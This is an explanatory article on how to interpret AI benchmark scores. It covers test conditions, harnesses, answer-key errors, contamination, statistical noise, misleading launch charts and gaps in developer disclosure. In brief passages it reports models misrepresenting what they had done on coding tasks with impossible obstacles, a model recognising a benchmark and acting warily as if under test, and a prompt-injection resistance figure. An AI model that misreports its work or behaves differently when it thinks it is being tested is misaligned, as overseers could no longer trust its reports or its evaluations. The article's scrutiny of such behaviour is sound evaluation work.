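In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, could solve about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the released model solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, its page for the old version of the test, Epoch AI suggests three possible reasons for differences between its results and OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a better internal harness, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on a different set of problems. An early version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch's later one had 290.

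The change in problem set can't explain the whole gap between 25% and 10%. A score of 10% on the 290 problems is 29 solved. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on that smaller set. Most of the difference must therefore come from the model, the harness or the amount of computation. OpenAI said at the December announcement that the result came from very high computation settings. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December model on its own puzzles, later reported that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products and run with less computation. People who quoted 25% as o3's score were therefore describing a system that customers never got.

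A score also depends on the number of attempts, because a model can solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 of the hardest FrontierMath problems, one through the ChatGPT website and one with Epoch's usual harness. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each run and eight (17%) in at least one of the two. Testers call the 17% figure "pass@2", and a company that reported it without that label would make its score look four points higher than in either run alone.

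Anthropic labels Fable 5.2's Remote Labor Index score as "high" effort. According to its footnote, unlabeled scores are from each model's highest available effort, so Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ran at their top settings, while Fable 5.2 ran below its own. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, Fable 5.2 scores 62 at high effort and 65 at "max", according to Mowshowitz. The 41.3% might therefore be an underestimate, although extra effort doesn't always help. Anthropic first wrote that Fable 5 did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, and later corrected this to high. Anthropic's page doesn't include a reason for using high effort on the Remote Labor Index, or the number of attempts at each project.

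### How the graders marked the work

An animation or a floor plan has no answer key, so in the 2025 study three people judged each piece of AI work against the freelancer's version, and the majority decided. They scored the work 1 if a reasonable client wouldn't accept it, 2 if it was as good as the freelancer's, and 3 if it was better. The automation rate counts the 2s and 3s. Judges had up to 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average.

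Mazeika and colleagues found that the judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly all of the AI work was bad at the time. Nearly half of the deliverables were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and some files wouldn't open. When almost all of the work should fail, judges will agree even if they can't tell good work from nearly good work. The researchers expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex. A model that passes 41.3% of projects must produce many more close calls than Manus did, and Anthropic's page doesn't give the agreement rate for Fable 5.2's work.

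It matters that the judges are people. The Decoder reports that when an AI model did the grading instead, it put GPT-5.5's score almost three times too high and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, its mid-2026 update on the index, confirms that people were still judging every deliverable. A reader who finds a Remote Labor Index score elsewhere should check that people did the grading.

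### Who ran the test

Anthropic doesn't say on its page who ran the test behind the 41.3%. Most of the Remote Labor Index's projects are private, and the Center for AI Safety's judges score the work, so Anthropic could hardly have produced the score alone. Anthropic also notes that it ran one robotics test in the table internally, but attaches no such note to the index. Most likely the index's makers tested the model before release, which would make this a third-party result, but that is a guess.

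Readers can check a score like this against the public leaderboards that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI each keep for the index. Epoch AI also lists scores, but it copies them from those leaderboards, according to its *Remote Labor Index* page. The same number on all these sites therefore wouldn't mean that several groups had measured it.

### Faults in the test itself

A test's answer key can contain errors, which usually make good models look worse. Epoch AI learned how common such errors were in FrontierMath only after models became good enough to help check it. It reported faults in two problems in January 2026. On May 11, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. When it released a corrected version on June 12, it had addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath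 Tier 4 (v2)*.

The corrected test has 338 problems, 43 in Tier 4, the hardest group. Scores went up and the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. Both o3 scores come from the uncorrected version, so both were probably too low. A FrontierMath score from before June 12, 2026 can't be compared directly with a later one, and often only the version number shows which test was used.

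Humanity's Last Exam has the same kind of fault. FutureHouse's figure of 29% for contradicted answers applies only to the text-only chemistry and biology questions, and has a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. Someone who answered all of those questions correctly would score only about 71%. The high error rate is less surprising because the exam's makers kept questions that leading models had got wrong. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question gets kept.

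SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, had supposedly been checked in this way already. OpenAI created it in 2024 by paying software developers to screen the original SWE-bench and keep 500 sound tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the test. It had examined 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that in at least 59% of them, the automatic checks rejected solutions that worked. By then, the best scores were around 80%, and many of the remaining failures were due to faults in the test, so a few points of improvement near the top no longer meant much.

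The Remote Labor Index has no answer key, so it can't have this fault. Its weak point is that it compares the AI's work on each project with the work of just one freelancer. If that freelancer's work was poor, an AI can pass with poor work too. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the samples in several rounds to remove unsuitable ones, but the freelancers vary in skill, so some must be harder to match than others.

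### Contamination

OpenAI's second reason for giving up SWE-bench Verified was contamination, meaning that test questions or answers had been in the models' training data. Companies train models on large amounts of text from the internet. Once someone posts a benchmark, copies of its questions spread to websites, papers and code collections, and some end up in the training data, usually by accident. A model can then remember an answer instead of working it out, and its score doesn't show which it did.

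SWE-bench was especially exposed to contamination because its tasks are real bugs from public software projects, and the original fixes are public too. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce either the original fix or specific details of the task description for at least some tasks.

Most readers can't run a check like that, but they can look for other signs, the simplest being the date. If a test's questions were online before the company trained the model, contamination is possible, and a company that has tried to filter them out will usually say so. A large drop in score on new questions of the same kind is stronger evidence. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match the popular public set GSM8K. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the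 old ones, while the strongest models did about as well on both.

A very high score on a test with a faulty answer key is suspicious too. A model that scored 95% on the exam's chemistry and biology questions would have given many answers that published research contradicts. It might have made the same mistakes as the question writers, but it might also have had access to the answer key.

A developer's access to a benchmark's questions is another warning sign. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in the old version. Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across its two runs, including five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI has (11%). Cheating would produce the opposite pattern. The numbers are small, but they are better evidence than OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems.

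A model may also have learned about a test without learning any answers. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, reported that Fable 5.2 recognised the test and knew of the paper describing it. The model treated suppliers' failures and customers' complaints as possible traps, and avoided financial risks. This caution partly explains its disappointing score, so familiarity with a test can make a model look less capable than it is.

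The Remote Labor Index takes more precautions against leaked answers than most benchmarks do. It keeps 230 projects private, and searches found none of the project descriptions. For the few projects where the human's work is partly online, it blocks those websites during the test. The ten public projects seem to count towards the score, but even if Fable 5.2 had memorised all of them, they could account for only about 4 of its 41.3 points.

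The private projects aren't completely secret, because testing a company's model normally means sending the briefs and files to that company's computers. Several of Anthropic's models have now been tested. If any of this material had reached the training data, a later model would have been trained on the assignments, but not on the freelancers' finished work or the judges' marks.

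## Comparing the scores of two models

Most people look up a benchmark score to find out which of two models is better. The two companies may have chosen different test conditions, and any difference that affects the scores can distort the comparison. Even when the conditions are the same, a small gap between the scores can be due to chance.

### Finding a test that both releases report

Two releases may have few benchmarks in common. Baack and colleagues recorded by hand the benchmarks mentioned in each model's main announcement, and most of those from 2025 appeared in only one developer's announcements. Of the 139 releases, 27 mentioned no benchmarks.

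The most common test, AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of the releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%. If companies picked their tests independently, two releases chosen at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time, and the tenth most common test about 6% of the time. These estimates are rough because companies copy each other's choices.

The choice of tests also depends on the type of company. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was the most popular test among Western developers and the eighth most popular among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench was the most popular for models that anyone can download and the 14th most popular for closed models. A reader comparing a downloadable Chinese model with a closed American one will therefore find fewer scores in common.

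Matching tests by name is safer than matching them by section heading. DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai have all presented LiveCodeBench, a coding test, as a measure of reasoning, while Alibaba has put it under "post-training" and "text". Two "reasoning" sections may also contain entirely different tests.

Baack and colleagues also found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. A rival may never have run such a test, though Campsie and colleagues point out that the test isn't necessarily a bad one, since companies often write new tests when the old ones stop measuring what they care about.

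When two announcements have no useful tests in common, the next place to look is the system cards. Baack and colleagues did not include system cards, so two models may share more tests than their figures suggest. Independent testers who run one benchmark on many models are often an even better source, because they usually test every model the same way.

### Checking that the conditions match

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time, and reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Google compared this with a score of 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. It also presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on the test.

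The two scores came from different methods. GPT-4's was "5-shot", which means that the model saw five example questions with answers and then answered directly. Gemini Ultra's was "CoT@32". CoT stands for chain of thought, or reasoning step by step. The model worked through each question 32 times, and Google took the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. Otherwise it used the model's single default answer. Google's technical report gives the results for both models under both methods:

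| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| CoT@32 | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 was ahead by 2.7 points when the models were given five examples and answered directly, and Gemini Ultra was ahead by the same margin when they made 32 attempts at each question. Google's headline comparison took one number from each row. Both rows are valid comparisons, but the first is closer to what a person got from a chatbot in 2023, since few people asked a question 32 times and counted the answers.

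OpenAI made a similar comparison the following May. Lawrence Chan reports in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o compared its MMLU score of 88.7%, achieved with step-by-step reasoning, to rivals' scores without it. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI's caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models were tested without step-by-step reasoning.

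A rival's score can also be out of date. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it compared the model's scores with GPT-4's from March 2023, although OpenAI had since replaced that version with GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan still thought Claude 3 Opus slightly better in practice, so Anthropic's conclusion may have been right even though its table didn't support it.

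Changing the harness can affect scores far more than changing the prompt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three downloadable models on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, in two harnesses: a minimal one they wrote themselves and a fuller one named R2E-Gym. In R2E-Gym, Mistral's coding model Devstral-2 solved 34.9% of the tasks, and DeepSWE-preview, which had been trained in that harness, solved 34.4%. In the minimal harness, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%, a lead of 32 points for Devstral-2.

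The grading software can also favour one model. On GPQA, a program has to find the model's chosen option in the text of its reply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that when OpenAI used a language model for this step instead of a fixed text pattern, GPT-4o's score rose from about 46% to 54%, while GPT-4.1's changed by less than one point. Using the fixed pattern for both models would therefore have made the gap between them look about eight points wider.

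The effect of reasoning effort on a model's score depends on the test. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), effort above the "low" setting adds little when GPT-5 only has to find information in a long document, but adds quite a few points on a test of reading scientific charts. Readers therefore can't apply a standard correction to the scores when two models ran at different settings.

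### The computer that runs the test

A model that works as an agent writes and runs programs during the test, so its score also depends on the computer it uses. Anthropic measured this effect in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), after noticing that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had treated that amount as a strict limit and stopped any task that went over it, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system was more lenient.

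Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, at six settings from the strict limit to no limit. The score rose by 6 points in total. Two things were going on:

- Up to about three times the recommended amount, fewer tasks crashed. Crashes fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely moved, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway.
- Beyond that, the score climbed by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6. The model could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

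On one task, some models start by installing a standard set of data science tools, and under a tight memory limit the computer runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need little memory. A generous memory limit therefore helps some models more than others and can change how they rank.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where giving models five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic tested several of its own models and found that the effect went in the same direction each time, but it hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. Scores also seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because Anthropic's service responds more slowly when busy, although Anthropic didn't measure this.

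Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of under 3 points on such tests unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. Terminal-Bench's developers have since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which should reduce the problem for testers who keep to them.

### How large a gap chance can produce

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its makers could have written. With a different set of tasks of the same kind, the same model would get a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much that score would typically vary:

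standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of tasks the model solved and n is the number of tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. A model that solves 75% of 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.94 percentage points, so its interval is about 75% ± 3.8 points.

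If the errors on two models' scores are independent, the error on the difference between the scores is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, which is larger than either error alone. For two models scoring near 75% on 500 tasks, the gap has to exceed about 5.4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

The size of the test makes a big difference, as the table shows for five tests at a score of 75%.

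| Test | Tasks | One task is worth | 95% interval for one score | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 3.3 points | ±15.5 points | 21.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 1.5 points | ±10.4 points | 14.8 points |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 0.4 points | ±5.5 points | 7.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.2 points | ±3.8 points | 5.4 points |
| MMLU | about 16,000 | under 0.01 points | ±0.7 points | 0.9 points |

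Some launch results easily pass this check. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index is far more than chance would produce. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra on the same test by only one project, which could be chance.

Other headline gaps are less certain than they look. Snorkel AI, which builds tests and training data, lists 66 tasks on its *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, so the 8.5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra that Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5 amounted to between five and six tasks. If the two scores are treated as independent, they would need to be about 16 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. GPT-5's lead over o3 on AIME 2025 (94.6% to 88.9%) was less than two problems.

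Neither of these AIME scores corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. With 28 correct answers the score would be 93.3%, and with 29 it would be 96.7%, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs to get 94.6%. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in the model's answers, but the test still has only 30 problems. If a tester ran the 30 problems four times and counted them as 120, the formula would give a standard error half as large as it should be.

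Some tests ask several questions about one text, and a model that misreads the text gets them all wrong. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing test results, standard errors that account for this grouping can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical testing software are 40 to 60% too small. Published margins of error, when there are any, may therefore be too narrow.

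### Why the same tasks give a clearer answer

The gaps in the table are calculated as if the two models' errors were unrelated. When both models do the same tasks, their errors are usually related, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores. A tester can remove the shared error by comparing the models task by task, which statisticians call a paired comparison.

Only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed affect the difference between their scores. If the first model alone solved b of the n tasks and the second alone solved c, the difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n.

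Whether one model's lead over another could be luck depends partly on how many tasks only one of them solves, which their overall scores don't show. Suppose one model solves 75% of 500 tasks and another solves 72%, a difference of 15 tasks. If the first solves 25 tasks that the second fails, and the second solves 10 that the first fails, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±2.3 points, so the 3-point lead is probably real. If those counts are 75 and 60, the interval is about ±4.5 points, and the same lead could be luck.

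Two models with the same score can solve quite different sets of tasks, as results from July 2026 show. Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place on Senior SWE-Bench, its own coding test. Each solved 33 tasks, a score of 34.7%, which implies that the test has 95 tasks. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, and 55 were solved by at least one.

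Based on these numbers, any two of the models both solved 19 of the tasks on average, and each solved about 14 that the other didn't. The paired interval for the difference between two models' scores is about ±10.9 points, compared with ±13.5 if their errors were unrelated. Pairing narrows the interval only a little, and the tied models could easily have a true difference of several points. The shared score also doesn't show which tasks each model solved, which a buyer might care about.

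Pairing can help much more than this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that in controlled experiments, pairing can detect differences several times smaller. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller recommends that developers publish the differences between pairs of models, with their standard errors and how strongly the models' results correlate. Release tables rarely include any of this. Readers who have only the two scores can use the gap that would be needed if the models' errors were unrelated as a cautious threshold. A lead above it is very unlikely to be luck, though a smaller lead may still be real.

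### The luck of a single run

Even on a fixed set of tasks, a model's score changes from one run to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times on all 500 tasks. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.) Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst.

Turning off the randomness didn't eliminate the differences between runs. At a temperature of 0, a model should always choose its most likely next token (a short piece of text), but tiny rounding differences in the computers still change the output. In one pair of runs on the same bug, the output was identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run, the model then planned to search for a particular piece of code and ended up with a fix in the wrong place, while in the other it planned to check the source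 code more widely and succeeded.

Pairing can't remove this kind of luck, but repeated runs reduce it. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with the typical variation they saw, a tester needs about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point improvement. Most tests of agents use a single run.

### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025

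On August 5, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 with a score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 with 74.9% and called it state of the art. The two models were apparently 0.4 points apart on the same test.

OpenAI and Anthropic reported SWE-bench scores on different sets of tasks. OpenAI said in a note that it left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". SWE-bench tests a fix by running automated checks, and if those checks don't work properly on a company's computers, a failure isn't evidence about the model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reports a score for all 500 tasks and notes that OpenAI's scores cover only 477.

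GPT-5's 74.9% of 477 tasks is about 357 tasks. What that would be out of 500 depends on how it would have done on the missing 23:

| Assumption about the 23 missing tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 fails all of them | 71.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 solves them at its usual rate | 74.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 solves all of them | 76.1% | 74.5% |

The 71.5% is a lower bound because it counts every missing task as a failure, although GPT-5 solved three-quarters of the others. GPT-5 would have needed to solve 16 of the 23 missing tasks to beat Opus 4.1.

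Some evidence suggests that leaving out such tasks makes little difference. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch excludes 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, 11 of which models had solved in at least one earlier run elsewhere. Dropping the 16 tasks would change GPT-5 mini's score on one public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI's 23 tasks aren't necessarily the same ones, so this doesn't settle GPT-5's score, but it makes 71.5% look much too low.

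The 23 tasks OpenAI left out for GPT-5 are the same ones it listed with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so it didn't choose them to flatter the newer model. In April, though, it also said that GPT-4.1's score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures. It didn't do that calculation for GPT-5, which would have put the model behind its newest competitor. Anthropic had also left out tasks. According to Epoch AI, it used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it got all 500 working.

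Maginative's *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 4.1, Beats OpenAI's o3* listed Opus 4.1's 74.5% against o3's 69.1% among its key points, without mentioning that o3's score also came from the 477 tasks.

The test conditions also differed. Anthropic ran Opus 4.1 in a simple harness with two tools and without extended thinking, its name for longer reasoning. OpenAI ran GPT-5 at high effort with a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI disclosed that the same prompt didn't help o3.

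Even if the two evaluations had matched in every respect, a gap of 0.4 points on 500 tasks is a difference of two tasks. The 3-point gap under the harshest assumption is still smaller than the 5.4 points needed to tell the models apart if their errors were unrelated. The two scores therefore can't show which model was better at fixing bugs, and a reader in August 2025 should have treated them as a tie.

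The test can't distinguish today's leading models either. In September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. Only four tasks separate first place from third, and Vals AI has stopped running new models because the test is saturated.

### Comparing bars on a chart

Many people see a comparison only as a chart, where the heights of the bars make a stronger impression than the numbers. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI showed its SWE-bench results in a chart whose bars didn't match their labels. The bar for GPT-5 without reasoning, labeled 52.8%, was taller than the one for o3, labeled 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as the one for GPT-4o, labeled 30.8%. Anyone who looked only at the bars would have thought GPT-5 beat o3 even without reasoning.

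Another chart from the launch compared the models' rates of deception on coding tasks. OpenAI gave them tasks with an obstacle they couldn't overcome, such as missing network access, and measured how often they misrepresented what they had done. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that the chart labelled GPT-5's rate as 50% and o3's as 47.4%, but drew o3's bar about three times as high.

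This time the bars were probably right and a label was wrong. In the system card, OpenAI gives the rates as 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for o3, so o3's bar should have been nearly three times as high as GPT-5's. The mistake made GPT-5 look worse than it was, while the mistake in the SWE-bench chart made it look better. That suggests carelessness more than an attempt to mislead.

OpenAI admitted the errors the same day. Altman called them a "mega chart screwup", according to Futurism's *Off the Charts*. The company corrected the charts in its blog post, but the originals are still in the launch video. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that he later explained that people had been working late and were very tired.

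A chart with correctly drawn bars can also mislead by leaving out a score. In February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of AIME 2025 results in which its two reasoning models scored higher than OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. The bars for xAI's models included a score labelled "cons@64" (consensus at 64). Under this method, the model attempts each problem 64 times and its most common answer is graded, similar to Google's method for Gemini Ultra. The chart showed only o3-mini's single-attempt score and left out its cons@64 score.

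OpenAI employees pointed out the omission within days. On single attempts, both of xAI's models scored below o3-mini at high effort. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, defended the chart, saying that OpenAI had published similarly misleading ones. But those charts compared OpenAI's models with each other, so they didn't put a competitor at a disadvantage.

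## Finding what a release document leaves out

OpenAI's employees noticed the score missing from xAI's chart because they had produced that score themselves. Most readers don't have that inside knowledge, but release documents tend to leave out the same things, so a list of common omissions helps.

The rates in the table below come from three sources. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 companies' disclosures against 100 criteria. Reuel and colleagues searched a large database of published test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results from nine large Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which drew on a Reuters story.

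| What is missing | How often |
|---|---|
| Settings of the test | 96.5% of published results lack at least one |
| Benchmarks and runs that went badly | Not measured |
| Time and computing power needed for a task | 11 of 13 companies |
| Amount of training data | 8 of 13 companies |
| Computing power used in training | 11 of 13 companies |
| Model size and basic design | At least 6 of 13 companies |
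| Use inside the company before release | Not measured |
| Rules for numbering and retiring versions | At least 6 of 13 companies |
| Results showing how well built-in safeguards work | 10 of 13 companies |
| How often another model answers instead | Not measured |
| Any safety result for the model | 826 of 857 Chinese releases |

### Check the linked documents first

Information missing from a system card may be in another document. For example, Anthropic's August risk report contains its main argument that the risk from Opus 5.5 is low.

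Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, measured how much the documents linked from a model's card add to the card itself. They looked for evidence on 20 ethical questions about how developers had made 26 code-writing models, such as whether programmers had agreed to the use of their code and how much energy the training took. The cards alone scored 1.77 out of 5 on average, and the cards together with the linked documents scored 2.82. None of the 26 cards had anything in the carbon emissions field, although some of the technical papers gave figures.

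Including linked documents reversed a trend in disclosure. From the cards alone, Xu and colleagues counted 14 large declines between one release and the next, and 7 large improvements. With the linked documents, they counted 7 declines and 16 improvements. A linked document may cover a different version of the model, so it helps to check the version number before relying on it.

Section headings are little help in a search because they vary so much. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in documents from five leading companies and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Developers put information about how to use a model under 97 different names.

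### Test settings

Reuel and colleagues' database held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks in June 2026. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule, and checked whether each one came with the temperature and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, they also required the harness, the test plan and the limits on the agent. They flagged the 48,698 combinations (96.5%) that were missing at least one of these settings.

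Counting a case as incomplete when only one setting is missing is strict, but a looser standard would hardly change the result. The output limit was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%, so at least 89.5% lacked both. Every agent test lacked both the plan and the limits.

Other settings matter more, though. Reasoning effort can move a score by several points, and a result could pass the check without reporting it. On some reasoning models, by contrast, users can't change the temperature, so readers lose nothing when a document omits it. The 96.5% is therefore good evidence of poor record-keeping, but it doesn't show how many scores are misleading.

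Reuel and colleagues then compared developers with outside testers on the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which the database had results from both. The developers' entries had 0.0% of the basic settings filled in, and the outsiders' had 16.6%. Some of this gap probably comes from how results reach the database, since zero across 180 pairs looks too extreme to be only the developers' doing. Some results arrive through converters for standard testing software, which can carry the settings over automatically, while others come from leaderboards or volunteers. If a developer gives a setting in a footnote and nobody copies it, the entry stays blank.

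The audit also found that only one party had reported the result for 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark. That figure is probably too high, partly because the database is incomplete, as the researchers warn. They list FrontierMath as a test that only OpenAI has reported for GPT-5, but Epoch AI publishes its own runs of leading models on that test. The software also matched only 77.4% of a sample of 200 benchmark names correctly, and a wrong match can make two reports of the same test look like separate tests.

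Among pairs that several parties had reported, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than 5% of the scale. Among the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported a score on the same metric, 94 (51.9%) had scores that differed by that much. The first figure is presumably lower because many of those pairs have no directly comparable scores. The second is the better guide to how often independent measurements disagree, but the sample is small.

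A gap of 5 points on a 100-point test can also be due to chance, as repeated runs of one agent on the same tasks have shown, and the audit did not account for this. Some gaps are far too large to be chance. Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact 61.8%. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the two organisations may have tested different models.

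In the audit, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of 28 descriptive fields filled in, or three fields. That figure is low mostly because the database had a descriptive card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, those with a card averaged 93% of fields filled in, and the rest averaged 11%. A benchmark without a card may still have a thorough paper.

### Runs and costs that companies don't report

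A published record can't show the tests that a company ran and kept to itself. Baack and colleagues found that companies choose their benchmarks selectively, but nobody outside a company knows how many benchmarks it tried first.

Outsiders occasionally get to see a company's private testing. Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena in 2025 and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A company that publishes only the best score from many versions, or from many runs of one model, benefits from luck as well as quality. Judging by the repeated runs of Bjarnason and colleagues, the best of ten runs would score roughly 1 to 3 points above an agent's average.

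A reader can still look for signs of selection:

- **Dropped benchmarks.** Compare the table with the one for the company's previous model. OpenAI explained why it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. If a test disappears without explanation, the new model may have done badly on it.
- **Missing comparisons.** In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses far more computation, with the ordinary GPT-5.4 in several tests of dangerous abilities. Without GPT-5.4 Pro on the chart, readers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the new model.
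- **Scores in a rival's card.** OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 resisted prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that the model reads) 99.8% of the time, without describing the test. Mowshowitz thought that was too high for a realistic test, and turned to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7, which had its own result for GPT-5.4.

Cost per task is also missing. Companies publish a price per million tokens, but a model that thinks for longer uses more tokens, so two models with the same token price can cost very different amounts to use. In the index, only IBM and the business AI company Writer gave the time and computing power needed for a defined task.

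When the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, it reported that the cheaper setting cost about $20 per puzzle. OpenAI asked it not to publish the cost of the more expensive setting, which scored higher. But the foundation disclosed that this setting used about 172 times as much computation, so readers could estimate its cost at roughly $3,400 per puzzle.

### Training data, computing power and size

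Wan and colleagues' index rates companies, using one main model for each. Two researchers independently scored each company on 100 yes-or-no criteria, and the companies could respond before the scores became final. The 2025 edition came out in December 2025 and was still the newest in October 2026, when Exame reported on it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

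The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. One passage of the paper lists 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then lost nearly all of that gain. Changes to the index may explain part of the drop. Only nine of the 100 criteria are the same as in 2024, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below the average. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Stanford HAI's own summary, *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, also mentions the new criteria.

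Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but none of them in 2025.

Companies were most secretive about how they built their models. They scored an average of 9.2 out of 34 points on this part, compared with 13.8 out of 30 on the model itself and 17.8 out of 36 on its use after release. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used for the final training run or the cost of building the model. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B cost $10 million, including only $2 million for the final run of its main training stage.

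None of the 13 companies published a measurement of the overlap between its training data and the test questions, so readers can't use the companies' documents to rule out contamination when interpreting a benchmark score.

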